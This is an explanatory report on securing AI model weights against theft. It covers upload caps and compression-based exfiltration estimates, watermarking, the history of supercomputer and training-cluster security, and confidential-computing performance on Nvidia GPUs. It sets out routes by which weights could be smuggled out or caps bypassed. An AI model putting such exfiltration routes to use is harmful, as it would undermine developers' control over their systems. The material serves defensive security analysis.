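The kind of product affects the speed of the theft even more than compression does. One image a day per user makes the theft about 50 times faster, because an image takes up much more data than text. The assumed 32-fold compression is slightly higher than any in the Qwen2 tests.

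The thief's odds of success depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance of detection. At that rate, a thief succeeds 89% of the time in the text-and-image case even without compression, so compressing the weights adds little. If the company had a 5% chance of noticing each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. Slowing a thief down is therefore most useful to a company that is also good at detection.

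The model leaves out two things that would help the defender. It keeps the daily chance of detection fixed no matter how much the thief does, and it ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines.

### Three defences within the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. One was to train the model so that its weights compress less well. This raised the number of bits a thief needs by 3–10%, so a ten-day theft would take eleven days at most.

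Another method was to rearrange the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. The researchers found that an attacker can largely undo the rearrangement. They recovered a working layer of a small model with little effort, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the method is not enough on its own.

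They were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks that record when and where a particular copy existed. Adding one took a tenth of a second on an A100, and the mark's full message was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since the thief in the compression experiments discards most of the bits and then retrains on up to 800 times as much text. The researchers also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but it could help a company prove that a model is stolen and find the leak.

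### Why a cap suits a training cluster

A company that serves a model to customers can't set its cap on outbound data very low, because it has to send them the model's answers. Suppose its machines produce one million output tokens per second, at about four bytes each. That is 4 megabytes per second of legitimate traffic, and a connection with that capacity can carry 2 terabytes in about six days. This volume is realistic, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which is more than a million per second across all its models.

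A thief who could use only a tenth of this traffic would need 58 days to copy out the weights, but compressing them 16-fold would cut that to less than four days.

Companies that serve models can also shrink the legitimate traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early full account of the idea by Ryan Greenblatt (February 2024), proposes keeping a weaker, less valuable model on both sides of the boundary. The strong model then sends only what the weak one could not have predicted. In a small experiment with older models, this required less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, a million tokens per second need only 125 kilobytes per second, and stealing 2 terabytes at that rate would take six months. At a tenth of a bit per token, it would take five years, but Redwood Research thought compression that strong was unlikely without further improvements.

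Rinberg and colleagues had a weaker model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions per problem, so the stronger model sent only ten bits. Depending on the test, the weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before. But a commercial service could not yet run on ten bits per answer, because the stronger model had the correct solutions, and on the easier tests the weaker model did almost as well when it answered its own questions.

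Another option is to check the model's answers for hidden data. In a method described in a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate, trusted server recomputes the model's output and looks for tokens that the model would have been unlikely to choose. In their example, a 1-terabyte model sits behind a connection that carries about 1,000 gigabytes a day. With this check, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would cut that to about two weeks.

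A training cluster has no customers, so it can avoid most of these difficulties. Training data and new code travel inwards, so an egress limit doesn't restrict them. The data that needs to leave is mainly logs, test results and the screens of remote staff. Even the cap of 4 kilobytes per second from the earlier example would let out about 340 megabytes a day, which is plenty for measurements and summaries if researchers do the detailed analysis on machines inside the boundary.

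Some training practices would have to change. A developer that copies a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another site every two and a quarter hours sends out about 1.7 gigabytes per second, far above any useful cap. Training one model across several sites causes the same problem because the sites must exchange corrections for every parameter. The finished weights also have to reach the servers that will run the model. Redwood Research suggests carrying them there physically, which avoids opening a fast connection that a thief could exploit.

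### What a cap cannot stop

A cap on network uploads wouldn't stop a technician from carrying out two terabytes in minutes on a pocket-sized drive. Redwood Research therefore proposes a building with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and no equipment comes out. That rule is awkward for a training cluster, where parts fail constantly and some systems keep pieces of checkpoints on each machine's own disk. The operator would have to store or destroy failed parts on site. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply leave physical theft as the only option, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence even without that guarantee.

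At 1 megabyte per second, an intruder can copy out 100 megabytes of source code in less than two minutes, and an encryption key is only a few dozen bytes long. If an encrypted backup of the weights is stored outside the boundary, stealing the key may be as useful as stealing the model. An intruder can also run the model on the company's own machines and send out only the answers.

If the cap is a number in a router's configuration, a network administrator can raise it, and so can an attacker with that administrator's account. A forgotten maintenance line would bypass the cap altogether. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) mentions a sturdier option, building only connections with a fixed, low capacity. Getting the weights out faster would then require installing new equipment, which guards or cameras are more likely to catch than a changed setting.

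## How training clusters were protected up to 2022

Builders of clusters based on Nvidia's V100 (2017) and A100 (2020) relied mainly on security practices from scientific supercomputing, whose operators had linked thousands of computers long before anyone trained a large language model. Upload limits for model weights are a more recent idea, and the older practices are a poor guide to how a frontier developer protects a cluster in 2026. The evidence about those practices comes mostly from published designs, which show what an owner planned or wanted to advertise and rarely include outside test results.

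### What AI took from scientific supercomputing

A large research supercomputer serves many scientific groups at once. Users log in through a few externally accessible machines and submit jobs to a scheduler, which starts them on internal computers. These internal computers mostly trust one another. They exchange data without encryption, and all read and write the same storage.

The main reason is speed. The machines in a large simulation exchange results constantly, so a small delay on each message slows the whole job. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) observe in *High-Performance Computing Security* that researchers may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow their work. NIST, the American standards agency, published this guide as SP 800-223. It came out after the V100 and A100 years, but staff of national laboratories and universities that run such machines helped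 write it. HPCwire (2023) traces its basic model to techniques already in use at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. The guide is therefore good evidence of common practice at scientific sites, but only indirect evidence of what AI companies did.

Shared storage is the weakest part of this design. The file servers usually rely on the requesting computer's operating system to check whether a user may read a file. Anyone who connects their own computer to the file system can therefore read and change everything on it. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on the configuration, full administrator rights on one computer in the cluster may amount to the same rights on all of them. In a training cluster, an intruder who took over one machine out of thousands could then read every checkpoint.

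The fast network weakens the defences further because it lets one computer write directly into another's memory. These writes bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its security checks. AI clusters adopted the same technique to exchange gradients quickly.

This makes the login point very important. A stolen password or access key gets an attacker past the strongest barrier, and intruders used stolen credentials in the 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers. Users also bring in their own programs and the software those programs depend on. One data-mining package requires 150 other pieces of software (Guo et al.).

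### The four zones of NIST SP 800-223

Guo and colleagues divide a supercomputer into four zones so that operators can apply strict rules where they barely reduce speed and looser ones elsewhere.

| Zone | Contents | Normal users | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login machines, data-transfer machines, web portals | Everyone with an account | Direct connection to outside networks; users can see one another's commands |
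| Management | Scheduler, configuration, logs | Administrators only | Its programs have high privileges and act on behalf of users |
| Computing | Compute nodes and the fast network | Users' jobs | Data left over from earlier jobs; little monitoring of fast traffic |
| Data storage | Shared file systems and archives | Users, through the file system | Too much data to scan or back up fully |

They strongly recommend separate physical networks for management, fast traffic between compute nodes, and ordinary user connections. An intruder on the user network then has no direct path to the switches or the scheduler. Administrators reach the management zone through an additional guarded machine or an encrypted connection with its own login.

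Guo and colleagues also recommend encrypting files with keys that belong to individual users or groups, so that even storage administrators can't read them. This would suit checkpoints well, but a training job needs the key to load a checkpoint, so an administrator of the compute nodes could still take the key, or the weights themselves, from memory.

Scientists move huge data sets between institutions, so operators often speed up outbound transfers instead of limiting them, by placing the data-transfer machines in a separate area without a conventional firewall. This is sensible for climate data that the owner wants to share, but it is dangerous for secret weights, because a connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model out of such a site in under three minutes.

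Many sites don't back up users' files by default because there is too much data. This gives attackers fewer places to steal the files from, but an attacker who deletes or corrupts the only copy does more damage.

Guo and colleagues call their publication a conceptual guide, not a checklist. Sites can't be certified against it, and private organisations don't have to use it. They also conclude that supercomputers lack adequate security tools. Malware scanners, for example, are mostly designed for single machines and are too slow for petabytes of stored data.

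### The follow-up overlay

NIST has since turned the zones into more specific rules. In May 2025 it released the first draft of SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), for comment. An overlay is a set of adjustments to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. This one starts from the 287 controls that NIST prescribes for systems of moderate sensitivity, adds one on simultaneous sessions, and adapts 60 of the 288 to supercomputers.

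The adaptations in the draft are a useful record of what operators thought they couldn't do:

- Encrypting traffic inside the machine "may not be practical at this time", so operators may use private networks that outsiders cannot reach.
- Users should log in with at least two proofs of identity, but the machines inside need not ask again while the user keeps the same identity.
- Operators often set the time after which a user must log in again to infinity, because an interruption could stop a long job.
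- Detailed logging has the highest priority in the management zone and the lowest in the storage and computing zones.

The last of these suits a scientific centre better than an AI developer. Someone who copies a checkpoint reads it from storage, often through a compute node, and the draft puts the least emphasis on logs in those two zones. An organisation could tighten the rule, since the draft allows further changes.

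NIST announced the final version of its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* on 4 May 2026. According to the abstract (Guo, Licata et al., 2026), it still builds on the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls. NIST has a stricter baseline for systems whose compromise would cause severe or catastrophic harm, and RAND's SL4 and SL5 are aimed at far stronger attackers than ordinary civilian systems are expected to face. The overlay lists safeguarding AI models among its purposes, whereas the 2024 guide listed research data, personal information and intellectual property as the things to protect.

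### Open and classified machines

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, were American supercomputers built by IBM with V100 GPUs, but their operators protected them differently. Scientists from many institutions logged in to Summit over the internet. Sierra, which had about 17,000 GPUs, ran simulations for the US nuclear weapons programme and moved to a classified network in 2019.

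A classified machine of this kind is air-gapped from the internet and from unclassified networks, but scientists at the other weapons laboratories may be able to work on it over dedicated links with government-approved encryption. Only people with security clearances may use the machine, and staff review anything that leaves it for an unclassified system. When a disk that has held classified data fails, the laboratory destroys it instead of returning it to the manufacturer.

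Most of the additional protection for classified machines is at the boundary. They otherwise have much in common with open machines, including schedulers and shared file systems. Guo and colleagues report that Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos worked with the Defense Information Systems Agency on a security configuration standard for TOSS 4, an operating system the three laboratories share. The standard appeared in 2022. A shared operating system makes both kinds of machine easier to maintain, but one software flaw may affect both, although an attacker would still have to cross the air gap to exploit it on a classified machine.

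NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems without special approval, and the government keeps most details of how it protects classified systems secret. The lack of public information about a particular defence at Livermore is therefore almost no evidence that the laboratory lacks it.

AI companies in the V100 years had little reason to copy Livermore. A weapons laboratory has a fixed group of vetted users and no customers, whereas AI researchers worked with public data, constantly downloaded new software, and published much of what they found. In a case study by the foundation that oversees the Kubernetes scheduling software (CNCF, 2018), OpenAI's head of infrastructure, Christopher Berner, said that the company wanted to spread its research as widely as possible. An air gap would have slowed this work, and at first the companies had little to hide.

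### Keeping users apart

On a shared cluster, each customer or project is a tenant, and tenant isolation means preventing one tenant from reading or disturbing another's work. The simplest method is to give each job whole machines, but a job can still leave data behind in the memory of the host and its GPUs. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting the GPUs, checking the firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and restarting the machine between jobs. Each restart takes up computing time, so operators have an incentive to skip it.

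Cloud companies add a hypervisor, software that runs each customer's system in a virtual machine and controls its access to the hardware. They also give each customer a private virtual network. These measures protect customers from one another better than from the provider, which still controls the hardware. Nvidia did not make confidential computing a standard feature of its data-centre GPUs until the H100, so customers in the V100 and A100 years generally had to trust whoever ran the host.

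#### Partition keys on InfiniBand

InfiniBand networks separate tenants with partition keys. A central program called the subnet manager gives every network port a list of these keys. Each packet carries one 16-bit key, and the receiving port discards the packet if the key doesn't match its list. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit distinguishes full members from limited ones. Limited members can exchange data with full members but not with each other. An operator can make a storage server a full member and its clients limited members, so that every client can reach the storage but not the other clients.

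A partition key labels traffic but does not encrypt it, so someone who controls a switch can read the contents. Anyone who takes over the subnet manager can rewrite the lists and connect partitions that were separate. The keys also provide no protection within a training job, because all of its machines have to be able to communicate with each other.

The larger the network, the more depends on these keys. Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers* quotes a description of Microsoft's largest training machines in which a single InfiniBand network spans tens of thousands of servers. Microsoft's ordinary cloud clusters use smaller networks, of 1,000 to 2,000 servers according to the same description, though Lockwood thinks the speaker meant GPUs. Some of these notes concern machines built after 2022, but it was already true before then that two clusters with separate cables and switches stay apart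 even if someone misconfigures the keys.

#### Splitting an A100

V100 users could share a GPU by taking turns or running programs side by side, but they competed for memory bandwidth and cache. The A100 introduced Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one chip into up to seven parts. Each part has its own share of the processors, memory and cache, so a program in one part can't address the memory of another, and heavy use of the other parts slows it down much less.

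Dividing an A100 into parts was valuable for small jobs from different users, but did little for the security of large training runs. A large run needs every GPU in full, along with the fast links between them, and A100s could not use those links while divided. The division also offered no protection against the host's administrator, who created the parts.

#### Management controllers

Servers usually contain a second, much smaller computer called a management controller. It runs even when the server is off and works independently of the main processor, firmware and operating system. Administrators of a cluster with thousands of machines need it to restart a frozen server or install a new operating system without walking to the rack.

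An attacker who controls a server's management controller can do the same. Security software on the server may not notice, because the controller operates beneath it. Guo and colleagues describe the usual protection, which is to connect the controllers only to the management network and let only authorized administrators onto that network. This fails if someone accidentally connects the management network to another network.

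An attacker can also reach a server's controller from the server itself, since a user with full administrator rights can often send it commands locally. This is a particular risk when a provider rents out whole machines without a hypervisor, because a malicious customer might alter the firmware and leave it in place for the next customer. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove the altered firmware, so the provider needs a way to check firmware that doesn't rely on the machine being checked.

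### OpenAI's clusters and the 2020 Microsoft machine

OpenAI's early clusters were a mixture of rented and physical machines. *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes the company's largest Kubernetes cluster at the time, which had more than 2,500 nodes and ran on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's largest jobs managed cloud machines directly, without Kubernetes. By January 2021 the company had reached 7,500 nodes, and *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) lists GPT-3 among the models the cluster supported. OpenAI emphasised simplicity because it let researchers enlarge their experiments without changing their code.

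OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, but it kept GPT-3's weights private and began selling access to the model in 2020. GPT-3's weights were therefore a commercial secret on another company's V100 hardware.

Microsoft announced a dedicated supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020. It had more than 285,000 processor cores, 10,000 GPUs and 400 gigabits per second of network capacity for each GPU server, and Microsoft ranked it among the five largest publicly known machines in the world. The announcement covers the machine's purpose, size and training software, but does not describe any security measures, for the weights or anything else. The closest it comes is a mention of the benefits of modern cloud infrastructure, such as rapid deployment, sustainable data centres and access to Azure services. TechSpot's *Microsoft and OpenAI team up on a monster of a supercomputer* also noted that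 Microsoft gave few technical details.

Companies often leave security details out of product announcements, so their absence doesn't mean the machine was unprotected. Azure already separated its customers from one another and guarded its buildings. Microsoft built the machine exclusively for OpenAI, which presumably removed most of the risk from other tenants, but OpenAI still had to trust Microsoft's own administrators and technicians.

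Outsiders can't conclude from the announcement that Microsoft encrypted the checkpoints, restricted who could read them or limited outgoing traffic, because it mentions none of these measures. The omission also suggests that in 2020 neither company considered the protection of weights a selling point.

### Google's TPU pods and the Titan chip

Google controlled more of its hardware than most other developers. It designed its TPUs and installed them in its own data centres in groups called pods. A v3 pod, from the same period as the V100, had up to 1,024 chips, and a v4 pod had 4,096. The chips in a pod exchanged data over direct links rather than the general data-centre network. Customers and internal teams could use part of a pod, called a slice.

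In Google's TPU v4, optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips, and Google can rearrange the connections for each job. Two slices made of different blocks have no direct optical path between them. This separation is harder to bypass than a label on a packet, but whoever controls the switches can still change it.

Google's best-documented protection from this period is the Titan chip, which addresses the firmware problem. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) presents it as part of a layered design in which Google also controls the firmware, the operating system images, the hypervisor and the buildings. DatacenterDynamics reported that Google had put a Titan chip on every motherboard it deployed in its data centres (*Google reveals details about Titan, its server security chip*).

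Titan is a root of trust, a component that other security checks depend on. When a server starts, the chip uses cryptographic signatures to verify that the server's essential firmware is the version Google approved. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (2017), a Google paper from the following month, explains how such a chip can sit on the connection through which many devices load their first software and check that software without relying on the devices' manufacturers. An attacker who had altered the firmware would then have to defeat the chip as well, and the provider would have a defence besides reinstalling the system.

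A check at start-up confirms that a machine is running the right software, but not that people use it properly. An engineer with permission to read a checkpoint can copy it from a machine that has passed every test. Titan also couldn't protect customers against Google, since Google designed the chip and decided which firmware to approve. Savagaonkar and Porter say they aimed to protect customers' code and data. That data includes the weights of models customers train in Google's cloud, but the design had no special protections for them.

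It is less clear whether Titan covered accelerators. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes Titan on servers, network equipment and other data-centre peripherals as of January 2025, which is too late to establish whether a TPU board in 2018 had its own root of trust or depended on the host's.

### Meta's clusters of 2017 and 2022

Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) is the most detailed published account of security in a training cluster from these years. It compares the new machine, RSC, with the V100 cluster Meta designed in 2017.

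| | 2017 cluster | RSC in January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 22,000 V100s | 6,080 A100s, with 16,000 planned |
| Training data | Open-source and other public data | Also user data from Meta's services |
| Internet access | Not described | No direct connections in or out |
| Encryption | Not described | From storage to the GPUs |

Security changed mostly because the data did. The 2017 cluster held material that anyone could obtain, so a leak of its training data would have done Meta little harm. It also ran 35,000 jobs a day, and strict controls on each one would have been a burden. In an interview published by Pure Storage, a supplier for both clusters, RSC's storage lead said the new cluster was meant for more than academic research. For example, Meta wanted to use real posts to train systems that detect harmful ones.

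Before data entered RSC, staff reviewed it to confirm that it was anonymous or had some other privacy protection. Meta then encrypted it and kept it encrypted in storage and on the network until just before training, when the system decrypted it in memory. Meta regularly deleted both the data and the decryption keys. RSC accepted traffic only from Meta's production data centres.

This differed sharply from scientific supercomputers, which treated their interior as trusted. Someone who stole a disk or tapped the path from storage would have obtained only encrypted user data. Meta went further and described the data as safe even if someone physically broke into the building. That holds for stolen disks, but not for an intruder who could read the memory of a running machine, where the data had to be unencrypted.

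Encryption from storage to the GPUs protects training data, but not the weights that training produces. Meta did not state whether it encrypted checkpoints, who could read them, or whether it encrypted the gradients that GPUs sent to each other. Isolation from the internet would have made both weights and user data harder to steal. But researchers must have had some way to log in and take finished models out, which the announcement does not describe.

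Meta had good reasons to put user data first, because a leak of private posts would have harmed its users and exposed the company to regulatory action, whereas it gave away many of its research models. The announcement is therefore not evidence of how Meta would have guarded a model it intended to keep secret. It is also Meta's own account rather than an independent assessment, although Meta claimed to have tools to verify at all times that its privacy and security requirements were met.

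Meta followed RSC with two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Meta (2024) said they built on the lessons of RSC, with a major emphasis on researchers' experience and productivity. The H100 also allowed developers to use confidential computing, a protection that neither the V100 clusters nor RSC's isolation had offered.

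## Confidential computing in accelerators since 2022

A cluster can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a GPU has to work on decrypted weights, and on older machines anyone who controlled the host could read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The CPU and the GPU each set up a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't look into, and encrypt the data that passes between them. Nvidia introduced this as a regular feature with the H100, after a limited preview on the A100.

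### How an H100 works in confidential mode

The GPU depends on a host processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Both technologies encrypt the memory of a virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold. This creates a confidential virtual machine, which the GPU then joins. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nvidia's white paper on the subject, describe the main steps:

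1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. A root of trust built into the chip checks that Nvidia has signed the GPU's firmware. The GPU refuses to run any other firmware, and its hardware blocks changes until the next reset.
3. The GPU fences off a protected region of its memory. One firewall keeps the host processor out of this region, and another keeps out other GPUs.
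4. The GPU driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU.
5. The GPU goes through attestation, which means it produces a signed statement about its hardware and software for the customer to check.
6. If the statement passes, programs can start. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU's state.

The signature in step 5 comes from a private key that Nvidia fuses into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can read this key. A verification service compares the GPU's statement with known-good values, and does the same for the Intel or AMD processor's statement about the virtual machine.

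Attestation is most useful when it controls access to a secret. In Nvidia's reference design for running models, the weights stay encrypted until a key server verifies the attestation and releases the key. A developer could encrypt checkpoints the same way, so that a server with altered firmware would not receive the key to load one.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and places it in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the data across the PCIe bus, the connection between processor and GPU, and decrypts it inside the protected region. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so an attacker can't record a message and send it again, and a cryptographic tag reveals any alteration.

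### Whom it stops

This design mainly protects a customer from the company that runs the machine. A cloud administrator with full rights on the host, or an intruder who controls the hypervisor, should see only encrypted data. The GPU also limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health and disables a hardware debugging port. These restrictions remove some of the hidden access that made management controllers dangerous in earlier clusters.

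A developer that owns its data centre can use the same mechanism to protect against its own staff. Host administrators and technicians could keep the machines running without being able to read the weights or take a checkpoint's encryption key from memory.

Confidential computing isolates a virtual machine from the outside but does not protect against threats inside it. A researcher who can log in to the virtual machine and open a checkpoint can still copy it, as can an intruder who exploits a flaw in the training software. Attestation confirms that a machine is running the approved software, so the machine will still pass if that software contains a malicious package nobody noticed. The customer also has to trust Nvidia and the maker of the processor.

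Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial-of-service attacks, since an operator can always cut the power. They include "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic on the PCIe bus, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. They don't say in the white paper exactly what separates the two.

Jain and colleagues note that the H100 and Blackwell control access to GPU memory but don't encrypt its contents, because decrypting weights at every use would be too slow. Someone who probed the memory or bypassed the firmware could therefore read the weights. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues instead assume that the memory is safe because it is inside the same package as the GPU. Neither paper tests whether the memory is safe, though researchers have defeated some confidential-computing protections in the laboratory.

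### From a single GPU to a rack

Nvidia has extended confidential computing first to all eight GPUs in a server, then to the links between them, and finally to a whole rack.

| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, basic mode | One GPU | None |
| H100, Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs and four switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
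| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted |

According to Nvidia's white paper, early access to confidential computing on the H100 began in July 2023 and general access in February 2024. The basic mode allows one GPU per confidential virtual machine, which is enough to run many models but not to train a large one. Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to the same virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink.

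Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance, and extended attestation to the switches that connect the GPUs. No other customer shares those links, so the remaining risk is mostly that someone taps them inside the server. A tap could capture the gradients, and often pieces of the weights, that constantly cross the links during training.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, but customers had to wait to use it. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user with eight GPUs couldn't get the links to appear in a confidential virtual machine and was told that support for the B200 would come in a later release. By August 2025, the white paper listed encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs.

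Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the NVL72 system as a single security domain that includes the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat called it the first platform to do this at rack scale. The CPUs are Nvidia's own Vera chips, so the customer no longer has to trust Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia, but protecting the GPUs still involves trusting a CPU.

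A frontier training run with 16,384 GPUs, like Llama 3's largest configuration, would need 2,048 eight-GPU Blackwell servers or 228 Vera Rubin racks. Traffic between these servers or racks has to leave the protected area, and Jain and colleagues point out that a single unprotected machine in the group breaks the chain of protection.

### Google, AMD and Amazon

Google, AMD and Amazon also offer confidential computing, but much of it protects the processor rather than their own AI chips. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, is one of the two processor technologies that Nvidia's GPUs rely on. Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rented out virtual machines with processor-level protection, and singled out Microsoft's Azure for combining it with protected Nvidia GPUs.

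Google also uses Nvidia's confidential computing for some of its own models. IT-Online reported that Google would offer Gemini on customers' premises, running on Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, to protect both the customers' prompts and Google's model. Google's Titan chip checks firmware but does not hide memory from the operator.

A protected processor doesn't automatically protect the accelerator attached to it, so it is not evidence that Google's TPUs, AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips can keep model weights secret from whoever runs the machine. A buyer comparing accelerators needs to know whether each chip can attest to its own firmware, isolate its memory and encrypt its links to other chips.

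### Small slowdowns on one GPU

Confidential mode hardly slows calculations. Programs slow down when data or commands cross a protected boundary, so the slowdown depends on how often that happens.

Running a model on one GPU requires few transfers between CPU and GPU, because the weights stay in GPU memory after loading. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured almost no loss of throughput for Llama-3.1-70B on an H100. The slowdown was larger for smaller models, which do less computing per transfer. With the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, users waited 18% longer for the first token, though the wait rose only from 46 to 55 milliseconds. The newer H200 also lost more performance than the H100 on the same model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady throughput gap between confidential and normal modes, and the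 larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

Confidential mode slows a GPU much more when model weights have to move in and out of its memory. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 as it swapped between several models. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on cut output by roughly a third. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting the models as they crossed the bus.

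The best measurements on Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with and without confidential mode on a single server with eight B200s and Intel processors. When serving a 229-billion-parameter model, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. This is close to Nvidia's claim that confidential mode retains up to 98% of normal inference performance. The loss rose to 14% when the answers were short.

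Confidential mode cut throughput by 34–39% for an eight-billion-parameter model running on one GPU with an unmodified version of SGLang, a common program for serving models. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the last one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait. After Asad and Grunseid changed the software to avoid this, the loss was usually around 1% or less. That test used a 72-billion-parameter model, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a separate timing test also showed a full recovery.

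They traced another part of the slowdown to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds. Bundling the commands almost eliminates this delay. These results suggest that customers would often want to change their code, even if they can protect their models without doing so, as Nvidia advertises.

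Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures. In their paper, they describe each test's set-up in detail and report the bad results along with the good ones. They measure only speed and assume that the protection works.

### Why distributed training can be much slower

Training on several GPUs involves far more crossings because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step. Lee and colleagues studied the simplest arrangement, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. With four GPUs, confidential mode made a training step 8.7 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

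The slowdown is so large because of the way GPUs combine their gradients. They are arranged in a ring, and each one passes pieces of its gradients to its neighbour. With *n* GPUs, a complete exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps. At each step, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. If a training step includes *k* exchanges, the number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU is

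4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, needed five exchanges per training step, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations. Training software splits gradients into many small pieces so that the GPUs can send some while still calculating others. Nearly all communication normally happens during these calculations, but encryption adds overhead for each additional piece.

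Lee and colleagues therefore tried sending fewer, larger pieces. In a test with two GPUs, they cut the number of transfers from 145 to nine. Each transfer cost 1.6 times as much, but the total cost of encryption fell by 90%. On four GPUs, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. (The paper also says that this change made training 7.3 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 rather than three, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.)

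These measurements are of encryption programs that the researchers wrote themselves and ran on the GPUs, because Nvidia had not released the drivers needed to test its own encryption between GPUs. The programs' running times were similar to those of a real H100 in confidential mode, but that check used only one GPU, so it could not validate the results for traffic between several. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example at a time and had little computing to do between data exchanges.

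Asad and Grunseid later measured training on real Blackwell hardware, which encrypts traffic in the NVLink circuits. The slowdowns were much smaller.

| Study | Hardware | Training job | Time per step, compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, standard settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, larger pieces | 3.03 times |
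| Lee and colleagues | Two GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2-XL, model divided between GPUs | 1.21 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 1.11 times |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the overhead of training in confidential mode as 10–13%, but this leaves out the 24% they measured with 8-bit numbers. They recommend using 16-bit numbers when training in this mode.

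The two studies used different models and software and divided the work differently, so the gap between their results doesn't reflect hardware progress alone. Both attribute the overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. If the 10–13% overhead applied to an entire cluster, a run at that price would cost about $8–10 million more, which is substantial but hardly prohibitive for protecting the resulting model.

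### Beyond one server

It isn't yet clear whether the figure would hold for an entire cluster, because Asad and Grunseid used only one server. Network cards in an ordinary cluster read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell system tested. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU.

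That route passes through the encrypted bus twice. Asad and Grunseid measured bus speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, and adding processor threads didn't increase them. A 400-gigabit link in Meta's Llama 3 cluster carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the bus could supply only a fifth of what the link can carry. How much this would slow a real training run depends on how often the servers exchange data. Lee and colleagues also expected encryption by the processor to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

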